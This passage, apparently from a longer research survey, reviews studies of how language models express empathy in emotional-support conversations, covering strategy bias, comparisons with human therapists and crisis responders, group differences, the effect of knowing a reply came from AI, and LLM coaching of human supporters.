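ChatGPT's bias towards certain support strategies grew when it was prompted to improve its replies without outside help. The bias rose from 1.38 to 1.60 when ChatGPT revised its first reply, to 1.53 when it wrote feedback on the reply before revising, and to 1.56 when it first reasoned about the seeker's state. Further rounds of revision strengthened its preference for the strategies it already favoured. Llama 2 70B's bias also rose, from 0.47 to between 0.53 and 0.59. Adding four example conversations to the prompt lowered ChatGPT's bias to 0.82, and using a finetuned model to choose the strategy lowered it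 further.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, suggest that a model's bias towards certain strategies reflects how well it knows each strategy from pretraining, as well as an uneven mix of strategies in the finetuning data. This would help explain why outside help worked better than having the model reconsider, which adds no new knowledge.

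It is less clear how much the bias harms seekers. When ChatGPT revised its replies using its own feedback, the bias increased, but raters expected the revised replies to satisfy the seeker more than its ordinary ones in 50.5% of comparisons and less in 24.5%. However, raters gave a failing score to 16.7% of the ordinary replies and only 3.8% of those ChatGPT wrote after being told which strategy the human had used. Choosing a suitable strategy therefore seems to prevent some bad replies, but replies can improve in other ways even when the model uses a narrower range of strategies.

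Newer models were not reliably less biased. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a bias of 1.38 for GPT-4.1 in emotional support, the same as ChatGPT's two years earlier. Llama 3 70B scored 1.54 and Qwen-32B 0.73. The set-ups differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

Huang and colleagues also tested planners, separate components that choose the strategy for a model. Two planners trained on simulated conversations raised GPT-4.1's bias to 1.61 and 1.80. Which strategies the planners favoured depended more on which LLM played the seeker than on which LLM played the supporter or judged the outcome. If a simulated seeker always responds well to reassurance, a planner learns to reassure. Giving the simulated seekers varied personalities did not fix the bias and often increased it.

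### Model therapists and human therapists

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 259 human counselling conversations that experts had sorted into high and low quality. This is more informative than comparing models with a single human's choice, which can't show whether that choice was good. The counsellors used motivational interviewing, a method of helping clients find their own reasons to change a habit.

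The researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to act as therapists. Each model wrote single replies within real sessions and also held whole conversations with simulated clients. A prompted GPT model then labelled 13 therapist behaviours. The table shows differences in how often these behaviours occurred, in percentage points. The first column of figures compares good human sessions with poor ones, and the others compare each model with the average human therapist. A dash means the main text gives no figure.

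| Behaviour | Good minus poor sessions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting emotions | +8.3 | +3.4 | +7.9 | +4.4 | +4.0 |
| Asking about experiences | +9.9 | −14.2 | −12.9 | – | −3.2 |
| Asking about emotions | +3.2 | −9.5 | −9.8 | −2.8 | – |
| Problem-solving | −9.2 | +31.9 | +23.1 | +19.9 | +8.5 |
| Psychoeducation (explaining problems or therapy) | −4.6 | +8.8 | +20.1 | +5.0 | – |

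The models reflected emotions more than the average therapist, as good therapists do. But they offered solutions even more often than therapists in the poor sessions, and most models asked too few questions.

The contrast is clearest when a client shares a negative emotion. Therapists in good sessions reflected the emotion 15.9 points more often than those in poor sessions. The models moved to problem-solving more often than the average human therapist, by 18.1 points for GPT-4, 16.6 for GPT-3.5 and 14.2 for Llama 2 70B. These three models responded better when clients described changing an unhealthy habit. They pointed out the client's strengths more often than average, which is also typical of good sessions. However, when clients defended an unhealthy habit, the models asked about their feelings less often than average.

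Within a session, GPT-4 also first helped a client make a plan 2.6 turns earlier than the average therapist, and first reassured them that their reaction was normal 1.0 turn later. Earlier psychotherapy research cited by Chiu and colleagues suggests that offering solutions before empathising can damage the relationship with the client.

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models often resemble therapists in poor sessions, but their averages over frequency, timing and response to the client are more mixed. GPT-4 was closer to good sessions on 33.7% of the measures and to poor ones on 32.1%, with the rest uncertain. The corresponding figures were 38.4% and 24.8% for Llama 2 70B, and 28.7% and 37.6% for GPT-3.5.

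The labels are also imperfect, with an average F1 of 0.58 for therapist behaviours, and they record whether a therapist reflected a feeling but not how well. Motivational interviewing is a particularly strict standard for judging advice because it relies on clients finding their own solutions. But someone who wants to know how to tell their parents about a failed exam may welcome a suggestion.

Some of these habits depend on the instructions. When told only to act as a therapist, GPT-4 asked about the client's experiences in 29.9% of its replies and offered problem-solving in 47.6%. One revised prompt raised the first figure to 57.0%, and another lowered the second to 26.5%. The other models were less flexible. GPT-3.5 asked more when told to but barely reduced its problem-solving (40.1% to 39.2%), while the Llama 2 models reduced problem-solving but did not ask more.

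### Models and people replying to the same seekers

The models in these comparisons are mostly from 2023, and neither study asked people to write new replies to compare with the models' replies. The *HEART* benchmark of February 2026 tested newer models and did ask people to write new replies. It uses 300 unfinished conversations, 280 of them from ESConv. Each stops where the seeker reveals distress or conflict, or asks for help. The researchers removed explicit plans for self-harm and other safety-critical content.

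Sixteen models wrote the next message for each conversation, and so did three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians. Every reply had to be one to three sentences long, which removes most of the advantage that models usually get from writing more. Five judges from a pool of 15 then compared each pair of replies without knowing who had written them. They had no scoring guide, only the instruction to choose the message that continued the conversation in the most natural and empathic way.

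The human judges preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with 17.4% ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's reply 57% of the time.

LLM judges compared the same kinds of pairs on five criteria: sounding human, acknowledging feelings, tracking the details of the conversation, moving it forward, and staying within the supporter's role. The table shows part of the ranking. The human entry uses the best of the three replies to each conversation, although the text sometimes calls it the average human.

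| Rank | Source of replies | Elo rating | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 1611.8 | 85.9 |
| 2 | Polaris 4.0 | 1604.0 | 80.1 |
| 3 | OpenAI's o3 | 1587.5 | 79.1 |
| 4 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1561.8 | 69.6 |
| 9 | Best human reply | 1510.0 | 53.0 |
| 10 | Claude 4 Opus | 1504.0 | 49.2 |
| 11 | GPT-4o | 1495.9 | 48.5 |
| 13 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1471.0 | 45.2 |
| 17 | Llama 3.1 70B | 1384.6 | 13.8 |
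| 18 | Original ESConv supporters | 1343.1 | 11.2 |

Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn the results of paired comparisons into a single scale. The expected share of wins for a system rated d points above its opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

By this formula, GPT-5 should beat an average opponent, rated 1500, in about 66% of comparisons, but its raw win rate was 85.9%. The order of the ratings is therefore more informative than the gaps between them. The win rates come from the LLM judges, but the paper is inconsistent about whether people or LLMs made the comparisons behind the Elo ratings.

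Eight models ranked above the best human replies and eight ranked below them. Models with greater general ability tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.70 with a broad index of knowledge, reasoning and coding). However, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and o3 had the same score on that index, and o3's rating for emotional support was 117 points higher.

The original ESConv supporters came last. This weakens Kang and colleagues' test, which counted those supporters' choices as correct, because a model's choice may have been reasonable even when it differed from the supporter's.

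Several of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris 4.0. The paper presents Polaris as the only system that both scored above the human level and responded in under half a second. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about Polaris's second place, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI also ranked above the best human replies, so the broader result doesn't depend on Polaris.

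### How far to trust the judges of fit

Across 1,125 comparisons, the LLM judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. When the human judges were divided, agreement between LLMs and people fell to 61.3%. In those cases the LLM judges were more likely to favour a warm but generic reply, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." This bias matters here because a test of fit should mark down replies that would suit anyone.

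Even so, the LLM judges rewarded more than warmth. On attunement, which measures how well replies track the details and emotional signals of the conversation, GPT-5 scored 91.3 out of 100, the best human replies scored 51.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 34.4. By this measure, the best models of late 2025 fitted their replies to the conversation better than people did.

The researchers nevertheless describe people as more adaptive, partly because people used a wider mix of strategies. People spread their use more evenly across 15 counselling strategies, with a standard deviation in frequency of 16.3 points, compared with 20.8 to 22.9 for the model families. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 points for people and 71 to 80 for the models.

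Part of this gap could come from the study's design. The human figures combine 12 writers, so the overall spread can be even when each writer relies on a few favourite strategies. The models were also instructed to acknowledge feelings, and the published description of the human instructions does not include this request. An even spread is also no evidence of good timing, because a supporter could use every strategy equally often but at the wrong moments.

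### Angry and resistant seekers

Sympathy is easy to accept for people who came looking for it. To test a harder case, the researchers had an LLM rewrite the seeker's messages in 20 conversations to make the seeker angry, sceptical or openly resistant to help. Some seekers were hostile from the start, while others became hostile gradually or suddenly.

The leading models lost their advantage in these conversations and only matched people. The human writers more often set a boundary or named the tension, for example by acknowledging the seeker's mistrust. The models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked before.

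This is a plausible weakness, but 20 conversations are too few to establish it. If each conversation counted as one independent contest, the margin of error on a 50% win rate would be about 22 percentage points either way, and the models' usual 57% is well within that range. Also, an LLM wrote the hostile messages, so they may not resemble how distressed people push back.

A single reply can't show whether a model recovers after a bad start. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMPA* for judging the whole conversation. In their test, the model talks to a simulated seeker who has a personality, memories of past events and some initial resistance. Each seeker needs a particular mix of being understood, having their emotion shared and being helped to act. A separate LLM checks each exchange for evidence that the seeker has moved towards or away from what they need.

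The method scores the strength of a reply's empathy separately from its direction. Suppose a seeker wants someone to understand why a promotion mattered, and the model responds with paragraphs of praise. An ordinary rating might be high because the reply is warm, but the praise misses the need and could make the seeker more resistant. Zhang and colleagues present one conversation in which replies that scored high for strength but poorly for direction led to ineffective support. Because the seeker's needs and reactions are all simulated, the example illustrates how misdirected empathy could fail, but not how often it does.

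### Good news and bad news

A well-fitted response also depends on whether the person is in distress. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2024) used stories that 126 students had told about the three best and three worst events of their lives. In the study, 2,586 online workers read the stories and rated how much empathy they felt, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o answered the same questions.

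GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people on average (3.62 against 3.23), and the gap was larger for sympathy and related feelings (3.89 against 3.05). Its ratings also rose more than people's when stories were more emotional and dramatic. People gave higher ratings when they felt similar to the storyteller, but similarity made little difference to GPT-4o's ratings.

GPT-4o's ratings exceeded people's most for the negative stories. For positive stories, its ratings were still too high on average, though by less, and they matched people's less closely from story to story. UC Santa Cruz's *AI chatbots perpetuate biases when performing empathy, study finds* describes this as a failure to empathise during pleasant moments, but the ratings don't support a claim that strong.

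The university's account also reports that GPT-4o empathised more when told that the person it was responding to was female. But in the experiment the paper describes, the researchers assigned a gender to GPT-4o as the reader, matching that of a human rater. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how the storyteller's gender affects a model.

More importantly, GPT-4o rated stories and did not reply to the people who told them, so its high ratings for "felt empathy" are not empathic behaviours. But Loh and Raamkumar found a similar pattern in actual replies, where the models' lead over people in emotional reactions was largest after bad news.

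### Differences between groups of seekers

Models that fit their replies to the person may also treat some groups worse than others. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences in replies to posts from Reddit mental health forums. Posters rarely state their race, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to infer it from the text. They then scored the replies with classifiers built on EPITOME.

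GPT-4's replies scored 2% to 15% lower for posters it took to be Black, and 5% to 17% lower for those it took to be Asian, than for White posters or those whose race it could not infer. The gap varied with the prompt. Human replies on Reddit showed a similar pattern, averaging 0.45 for Black posters, 0.44 for Asian posters and 0.50 for the other two groups.

These comparisons can't separate any effect of a poster's race from the effects of other differences between posts. People in different groups may have written about different problems or in different forums. The sample was also uneven, with 253 posts from people inferred to be Black and only 47 from people inferred to be White.

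A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of race. The researchers took 11 posts with no clues to the writer's identity and added either a direct statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's overall score stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 in every version, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. Its average score for emotional reactions was 1.34 for the Black versions and 1.36 for the White ones. Scores for crowdworkers' replies varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54 overall. The gap in the real posts may therefore come mainly from their content or style, although 11 posts are too few to rule out a small effect of race.

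Instructions also affected the gap. GPT-4 no longer showed statistically significant differences between groups when instructed to consider the poster's race, gender and age. Significant differences remained when it was instructed not to use this information. Results for GPT-3.5 and for a model trained on mental health data were mixed.

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, varied the writer's identity on a larger scale. They gave four models 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences and described the writer in 315 ways, combining age, gender and culture. Because each account stayed the same, any consistent change in the replies came from the description.

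All four models scored lowest on the EPITOME measures when told only that the user came from a "Confucian" culture, one of eight groups on a widely used map of world values. But effects often changed when the description combined several details. Describing the user to Llama 3 70B only as 55 or older lowered its exploration score by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the description also covered gender and culture, age made almost no difference (−0.003). The effect of one characteristic alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when it is also given other details about the user.

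Some of the adaptation was stereotyped. Llama's replies used "filial" and "piety" unusually often for Confucian users, "mate" and "dude" for men, and "prayer" for users from Catholic and Orthodox Europe. Stating the user's background in the prompt may have encouraged this, since a model could treat it as a request to mention that background. In ordinary conversations, a model would usually have to infer the background, which Malik and colleagues did not test.

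Equal scores across groups are not necessarily the right goal, because a model could achieve them by giving everyone the same reassurance. A model that asks a teenager more questions than a 60-year-old might be adapting well. To tell useful adaptation from bias, researchers would need to ask members of each group whether the replies suited them, which neither study did.

In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of dialogue support for post-traumatic stress disorder, participants who were not White rated the models' empathy slightly higher than White participants did. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the averages were 3.81 and 3.53. The differences were not statistically significant, and the study had too few participants from most racial groups to examine each group separately.

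## Do people rate the models' replies as more empathic, and do they feel helped?

Many studies have found that readers who don't know who wrote a reply usually find a model's reply more empathic than a person's, but most of these readers were judging replies to someone else's problem. People who receive the support themselves have more mixed reactions, and they rate replies lower when they believe a machine wrote them.

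### The pooled results

*AI-Generated Empathy* by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) is the broadest summary, covering 23 studies according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. In the most common design, people and models replied to short descriptions of someone who needed support, and a separate group rated how empathic the replies seemed. Gueorguieva and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the review, report that all 19 effects the review pooled favoured the models, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54.

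Hedges' g is an effect size, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the ratings:

g = J × (average for models − average for people) / s

Here s is the pooled within-group standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen model reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one with probability Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For g = 0.54, this is about 65%.

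The gap looks larger in healthcare. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. A slightly different set of 13 studies had usable data for pooling, and together they showed a difference of 0.87 standard deviations in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). By the formula above, the chatbot's reply would be rated more empathic in 73% of comparisons.

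However, the results vary so much between studies that the average doesn't describe any particular setting well. Howcroft and colleagues report an I² of 97%, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. The table shows six of the pooled results.

| Messages | Human writers | Difference in favour of AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
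| Complaints from patients | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
| Medical questions on Reddit | Physicians | 1.91 |
| Mental health questions on Reddit | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 |
| Messages from patients to their own clinic | Physicians, nurses and other staff | 0.48 |
| Emails about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Dermatology messages from the writers' own patients | Dermatologists | −0.99 |

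Only two of the 15 studies used replies that professionals had written to their own patients, with access to the patients' records. The one with neurologists found a fairly small advantage for AI, the smallest of any study that favoured it. The other found a large advantage for the dermatologists. The neurologist study was the only one to use a validated questionnaire, but it tested only four emails. By contrast, the physicians on Reddit were answering strangers in their spare time and may have aimed only to give correct information.

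The length of a reply also affects its rating. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the surgical staff's, but its brief replies did not score significantly higher.

In none of these studies did the patients who had asked the questions rate the replies. The mental health comparison, which comes closest to emotional support, had two raters, a psychology undergraduate and a psychologist in training. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six.

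### Who wrote the human replies

How much more empathic a model's replies seem than people's depends on who wrote the human replies and how hard they tried. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) chose 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. A single research assistant with training in psychology, who did not know the hypotheses, wrote all the human replies. Lee and colleagues asked for replies of 100 to 150 words that would best help the person feel better, and allowed personal stories. They call the work time-consuming but don't say how long it took.

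GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral got similar instructions, and 193 raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Each rater saw every reply to a post.

| Source | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to show high empathy | 4.14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.09 |
| Llama 2 | 4.09 |
| Mistral | 3.70 |
| Research assistant | 3.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to show low empathy | 2.21 |

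Asking GPT-4 Turbo for extra empathy did not significantly change its ratings, perhaps because its ordinary replies already scored near the highest these raters would give. The low-empathy version told the writer that a heartbroken colleague would "get over it", which shows that raters did not simply reward fluent prose.

Hundreds of raters give a precise estimate of how one person's 15 replies compare with a model's, but they can't make up for having only one writer. The first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues is more informative because it had 27 hired writers, and its result was similar. The writers' replies averaged 3.71 for empathy and the three models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20, a difference of 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. Length can't explain this gap, because the human replies were on average at least as long as each model's.

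In a second study by Lee and colleagues, which used only model replies, those containing words such as "sorry", "really sorry", "valid" and "understanding" tended to get higher ratings. These words are typical of the concern and validation that models often express. The researchers did not vary the words experimentally, so people may have liked these replies for other reasons.

### Separate raters for each source

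Ratings can depend on which other replies a rater sees. Welivita and Pu (2024) avoided this in *Is ChatGPT More Empathetic than Humans?* by giving each group of 200 raters replies from only one source. Each rater judged ten replies as bad, okay or good, compared with how they would have responded themselves.

The human replies came from crowdworkers in 2,000 EmpatheticDialogues conversations and averaged 28 words. Welivita and Pu asked GPT-4 for replies of about the same length, and it wrote 35 to 37 words. The length limit removes most of the advantage GPT-4 could gain from writing longer replies, but the crowdworkers' replies are still a low standard for comparison, as in earlier studies with this dataset.

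Half of GPT-4's replies came from a prompt that defined cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy and asked for an empathic response. The raters' tutorial included the same definition, so this prompt gave GPT-4 something close to the rating criteria. The other half came from a prompt that only set the length. On average, GPT-4's replies were rated about 10% higher than the crowdworkers'. For positive emotions, the length-only prompt did best, with ratings 13% higher than the crowdworkers'. GPT-4 therefore seems to respond to emotional messages in a way that people find empathic, even when the prompt doesn't ask for empathy.

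A follow-up with the same design added Llama 2, Gemini Pro and Mixtral, for a total of 1,000 raters. The table shows how many more "good" ratings each model received than the crowdworkers did.

| Model | All emotions | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +31% | +36% | +27% |
| Llama 2 70B | +24% | +28% | +20% |
| Mixtral | +21% | +25% | +17% |
| Gemini Pro | +10% | +6% (not significant) | +13% |

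Three of the four models had a larger lead in readers' ratings after good news than after bad news. This is surprising because Loh and Raamkumar found that models' lead in expressing emotional reactions was largest after bad news. Expressing more sympathy evidently does not guarantee a larger lead in ratings, although the two studies used mostly different models and prompts.

The largest gain for a single emotion was for "apprehensive", where GPT-4 got about twice as many good ratings as the crowdworkers. Its gains were also large for "surprised" (+79%), "anxious" (+75%) and "grateful" (+65%). Each figure is based on about 60 replies per source. With 32 emotions and four models there are 128 comparisons, so about six would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. At least 27 did, so the general pattern is real even if some individual results are not.

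One human reply that got a "bad" rating shows how people can score lower than the models. The speaker wrote that their grandmother still made sure they had good food to eat. The crowdworker answered that his own mother still tried to send him food, and that he was a grown man. The models called the grandmother's gesture thoughtful or sweet and said that it showed her care. Many people share their own experience to show understanding, but here it moved the conversation away from the speaker.

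In a pilot for this work, raters agreed little even on the three-point scale (a weighted kappa of 0.28), and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with automatic EPITOME scores for emotional reactions. A high score for empathic behaviours is therefore weak evidence that readers will find a reply empathic, and vice versa.

### Trained crisis responders

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) tested AI against a harder comparison than crowdworkers or one research assistant, in four preregistered experiments with 556 participants. The human replies came from ordinary people and professional crisis responders, and the scenarios were both positive and negative, according to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*. Participants judged the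 AI's replies to be more compassionate than even the professionals'.

Careless human writing is therefore unlikely to explain all of the models' lead. But crisis responders train to help people in conversation, and writing a response to a fixed scenario uses only part of that skill. The participants were also third parties, so the experiments measured how compassionate the responses seemed, not how much they would have helped a person in crisis. In the HEART benchmark, which used ongoing conversations, models won 57% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, a smaller lead than the pooled studies suggest.

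Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, offers an explanation for the models' lead that doesn't require them to have unusual understanding. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, a model combines patterns from many people's writing, so individual writers' blunders tend to cancel out. Similarly, the average of many guesses at an animal's weight can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

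The spread of scores in *Empathy on Demand* fits this account. An LLM judge used a 1-to-7 scale to score replies to people facing verbal harassment. For perspective-taking, the standard deviation was 0.38 for models, 1.42 for untrained people and 1.56 for mental health professionals. The models rarely wrote a poor reply, while people wrote many. So a good human reply may be as good as a model's even when the models' average is higher. But the gap between the averages in this study (5.86 for models, 2.64 for professionals) is too large for consistency to be the whole explanation.

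### The effect of the AI label

The studies above concealed who had written each reply, but in ordinary use, people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Ong and colleagues write that people rate AI-generated language as more empathic, but rate the same kind of text as less empathic when they believe it came from AI.

To isolate the second effect, researchers need to change the label while keeping the text the same. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. The procedure of the first, as *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* quotes it, went as follows:

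1. The researchers told each participant that their partner was either an AI or another participant.
2. The participant described a recent emotional experience.
3. The participant waited 60 seconds, supposedly while the partner wrote a reply.
4. Everyone received a reply that an AI had written about their particular experience.

Participants who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic. The model produced every reply in the same way, so the difference must come from who participants believed had written them. Participants were also describing their own experiences, which makes the result more relevant to real support than ratings by bystanders.

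Gueorguieva and colleagues report that Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found AI-generated messages made people feel more heard than human ones, but an AI label made the messages seem less empathic. Howcroft and colleagues describe online support chats where replies written with AI help seemed more empathic than human ones until users learned about the AI.

A likely reason is that people value the effort behind a reply as well as its words. Unlike a chatbot, a friend who listens for an hour has given up that time. People may also find concern less credible when it comes from something they believe has no feelings. If these explanations are right, better writing won't remove the penalty, because neither depends on what the reply says.

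### Does AI keep its lead when people know the source?

The two effects work against each other, so the practical question is which is larger. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI empathy and gave everyone what they had chosen. People tended to choose a human, but those who received AI empathy rated it higher. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first study in which people knew the source and still rated AI above humans.

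But in that design, only people who had chosen AI rated it, and they may have been more favourable to AI from the start. Shi and colleagues dealt with this by asking participants to choose a partner and then assigning one at random. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, and spent five minutes exchanging messages about a recent emotional experience. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were other participants, who had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathic. The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

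| First choice | Assigned partner | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 358 |
| AI | Human | 258 |
| Human | AI | 171 |
| Human | Human | 157 |

Among people who had chosen AI, those paired with an AI rated their partner's empathy higher than those paired with a human did. The difference, calculated from the published test statistic, was about 0.50 standard deviations, close to the average in studies that concealed the source. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI had no significant advantage in perceived empathy, enjoyment or desire to continue.

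The title slightly overstates the results. Even among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI were more satisfied than those who got a human, by about 0.28 standard deviations. The difference for people who had wanted AI was about 0.76. This secondary result was significant only when Shi and colleagues combined the two experiments.

An LLM judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI, so the same behaviour produced different experiences in different people. The experiments can't show why, because participants' initial preferences weren't randomly assigned. Getting one's choice may improve the experience, or people who prefer AI may like its replies more.

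Between 63% and 70% of participants in these two experiments initially chose the AI, the opposite of the preference in the study by Wenger and colleagues. The alternative here was a live conversation with a stranger, and people who chose the AI expected the stranger to be much more judgemental. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how AI support compares with support from a friend.

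### Do people lack empathy, or practice in expressing it?

If trained writers also score below models, the reason may be that people don't know how to express their concern in writing, rather than that they care too little. In the Lend an Ear experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested whether people can learn to express it. The experiment scores supporters on six behaviours, such as validating feelings and avoiding unsolicited advice.

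Each of the 968 participants held three four-minute text conversations with an LLM playing someone with a problem at work or in the family. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, which differed in what happened between conversations. The first group got no feedback. The second watched two videos of a human coach, lasting 57 and 35 seconds. The third got personal feedback on their conversation from an LLM coach, which could also answer questions about it. The fourth got both the videos and the LLM coach.

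| Condition | Participants who reliably improved (%) | Effect on the overall score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.9 | – |
| Videos | 9.0 | 0.55 |
| LLM coach | 21.6 | 0.98 |
| Videos and LLM coach | 26.3 | 1.26 |

"Reliably" here means by more than measurement error would explain. The average effects are large for such brief training, but about three quarters of the people with an LLM coach did not improve reliably. One standard deviation was 2.9 points on a scale that runs from −12 to 12.

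The coach improved all six behaviours. Participants asked more questions, validated more and gave less unsolicited advice. They did not write more words or send more messages, so the change was in what they wrote. They seldom copied the coach. Only 1.3% of conversations in the coach-only group contained a full phrase it had recommended.

Participants' initial empathy scores on two self-report questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the differences in performance. Their assessments of their own conversations were no more reliable. Afterwards, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the LLM judge gave only 9% those ratings.

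These results support the idea that expressing empathy is a skill separate from feeling it. However, the participants may have felt less empathy than they reported, because people can flatter themselves when answering questionnaires about empathy. A person could also feel little for a partner they know is a program.

The coach and the judge worked from the same principles, so participants may partly have learned to satisfy the rubric. To check, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. These raters chose the one with the higher LLM score 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by one. Kumar and colleagues equate the coach's average effect with winning about two thirds of such comparisons, but their regression implies about 58% for a difference of 2.9 points. Other people can see the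 improvement, but it is more modest than the effect in standard deviations suggests.

People can also become skilled at this kind of support through practice and still differ from one another much more than models do. The researchers measured how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message by another supporter in the same situation. Simulated supporters, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged about 0.18 to 0.20, while the highest-scoring tenth of human conversations averaged 0.35 to 0.38.

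### What recipients say about their own conversations

Users know things that an outside rater doesn't, such as what they wanted from the conversation. In *SENSE-7*, users rated each reply and the whole conversation. A single poor reply substantially lowered the conversation's overall rating and was associated with lower engagement. Rates of empathic behaviours don't reflect this effect, because a model that validates the user in nine replies and misunderstands them in the tenth still has a very high rate of validation.

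Participants in *SENSE-7* particularly valued signs that the model had understood their situation and tailored its reply to it. Those who habitually handle emotions by rethinking a situation wanted less empathy than other participants when discussing personal or work problems. An LLM classifier predicting the ratings on five levels from the conversations was right 48.7% of the time, so perceived empathy evidently depends partly on things that are not in the text.

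People do not always prefer more empathy. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found that participants in a pilot of an exercise-coaching chatbot rated the version without added empathy as more enjoyable and satisfying. The empathic version wrote longer replies and expressed empathy in every message. A small pilot about exercise provides little evidence about conversations on grief or fear, but it is a plausible example of how empathy that works once can become tiresome when repeated.

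The second experiment in *Empathy on Demand* comes close to addressing whether particular behaviours help people, rather than whether people like them. Its 431 participants read a case of verbal harassment along with replies from GPT-4o, untrained people and mental health professionals. They rated each reply for three behaviours, and also rated how heard it made them feel and how able they felt to cope.

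| Behaviour | GPT-4o | Professionals | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 4.95 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Validation | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Encouraging action | 5.22 | 3.61 | – |

The study links these behaviours to feeling heard and to greater confidence in coping. However, participants only imagined themselves in the situation. They also rated the behaviours and their own reactions in the same sitting, so a reply they liked may have received high ratings on everything.

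The LLM judge scored models more than three points higher than professionals on both perspective-taking and validation. Human participants also rated the models higher, but by only 0.72 and 1.18 points. The participants rated only a sample of the replies and answered different questions from the judge, but the contrast suggests that an LLM judge can exaggerate the advantage people experience.

In a longer trial with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. In the personal group, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Neither figure changed much in the impersonal group.

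The researchers then compared these preferences with how often ChatGPT showed certain behaviours. For each increase of one standard deviation in how often it validated feelings, the odds of choosing AI afterwards were 1.98 times as high. For expressions of empathy, they were 1.79 times as high. Asking for personal information made no significant difference.

The trial did not assign validation at random, so it does not establish that validation draws people towards AI. People who shared more problems also had 1.91 times the odds of choosing AI, and someone who shares problems gives a model more to validate. Some users' openness could have led to both the validation and the preference for AI.

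A stronger preference for AI could mean that the conversations helped, that they were merely easier than talking to people, or that users had grown used to them, so it also doesn't show that users felt better. Shi and colleagues leave the effects on wellbeing and on people's actual choice of support to later work.

Trials of complete chatbots have measured health more directly. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2025 clinical trial suggesting that a generative therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The trial tested the whole program, including any therapeutic exercises, so it can't show whether validation or consolation contributed.

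None of the studies described here links a particular empathic behaviour to later wellbeing. To test for such a link, researchers would need to give distressed people replies that differ in one behaviour, for example with and without validation, and then follow those people for weeks. The existing ratings show that people often like what models write and sometimes feel heard, but not which behaviours leave them better off.

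## How does finetuning on example dialogues change the behaviours?

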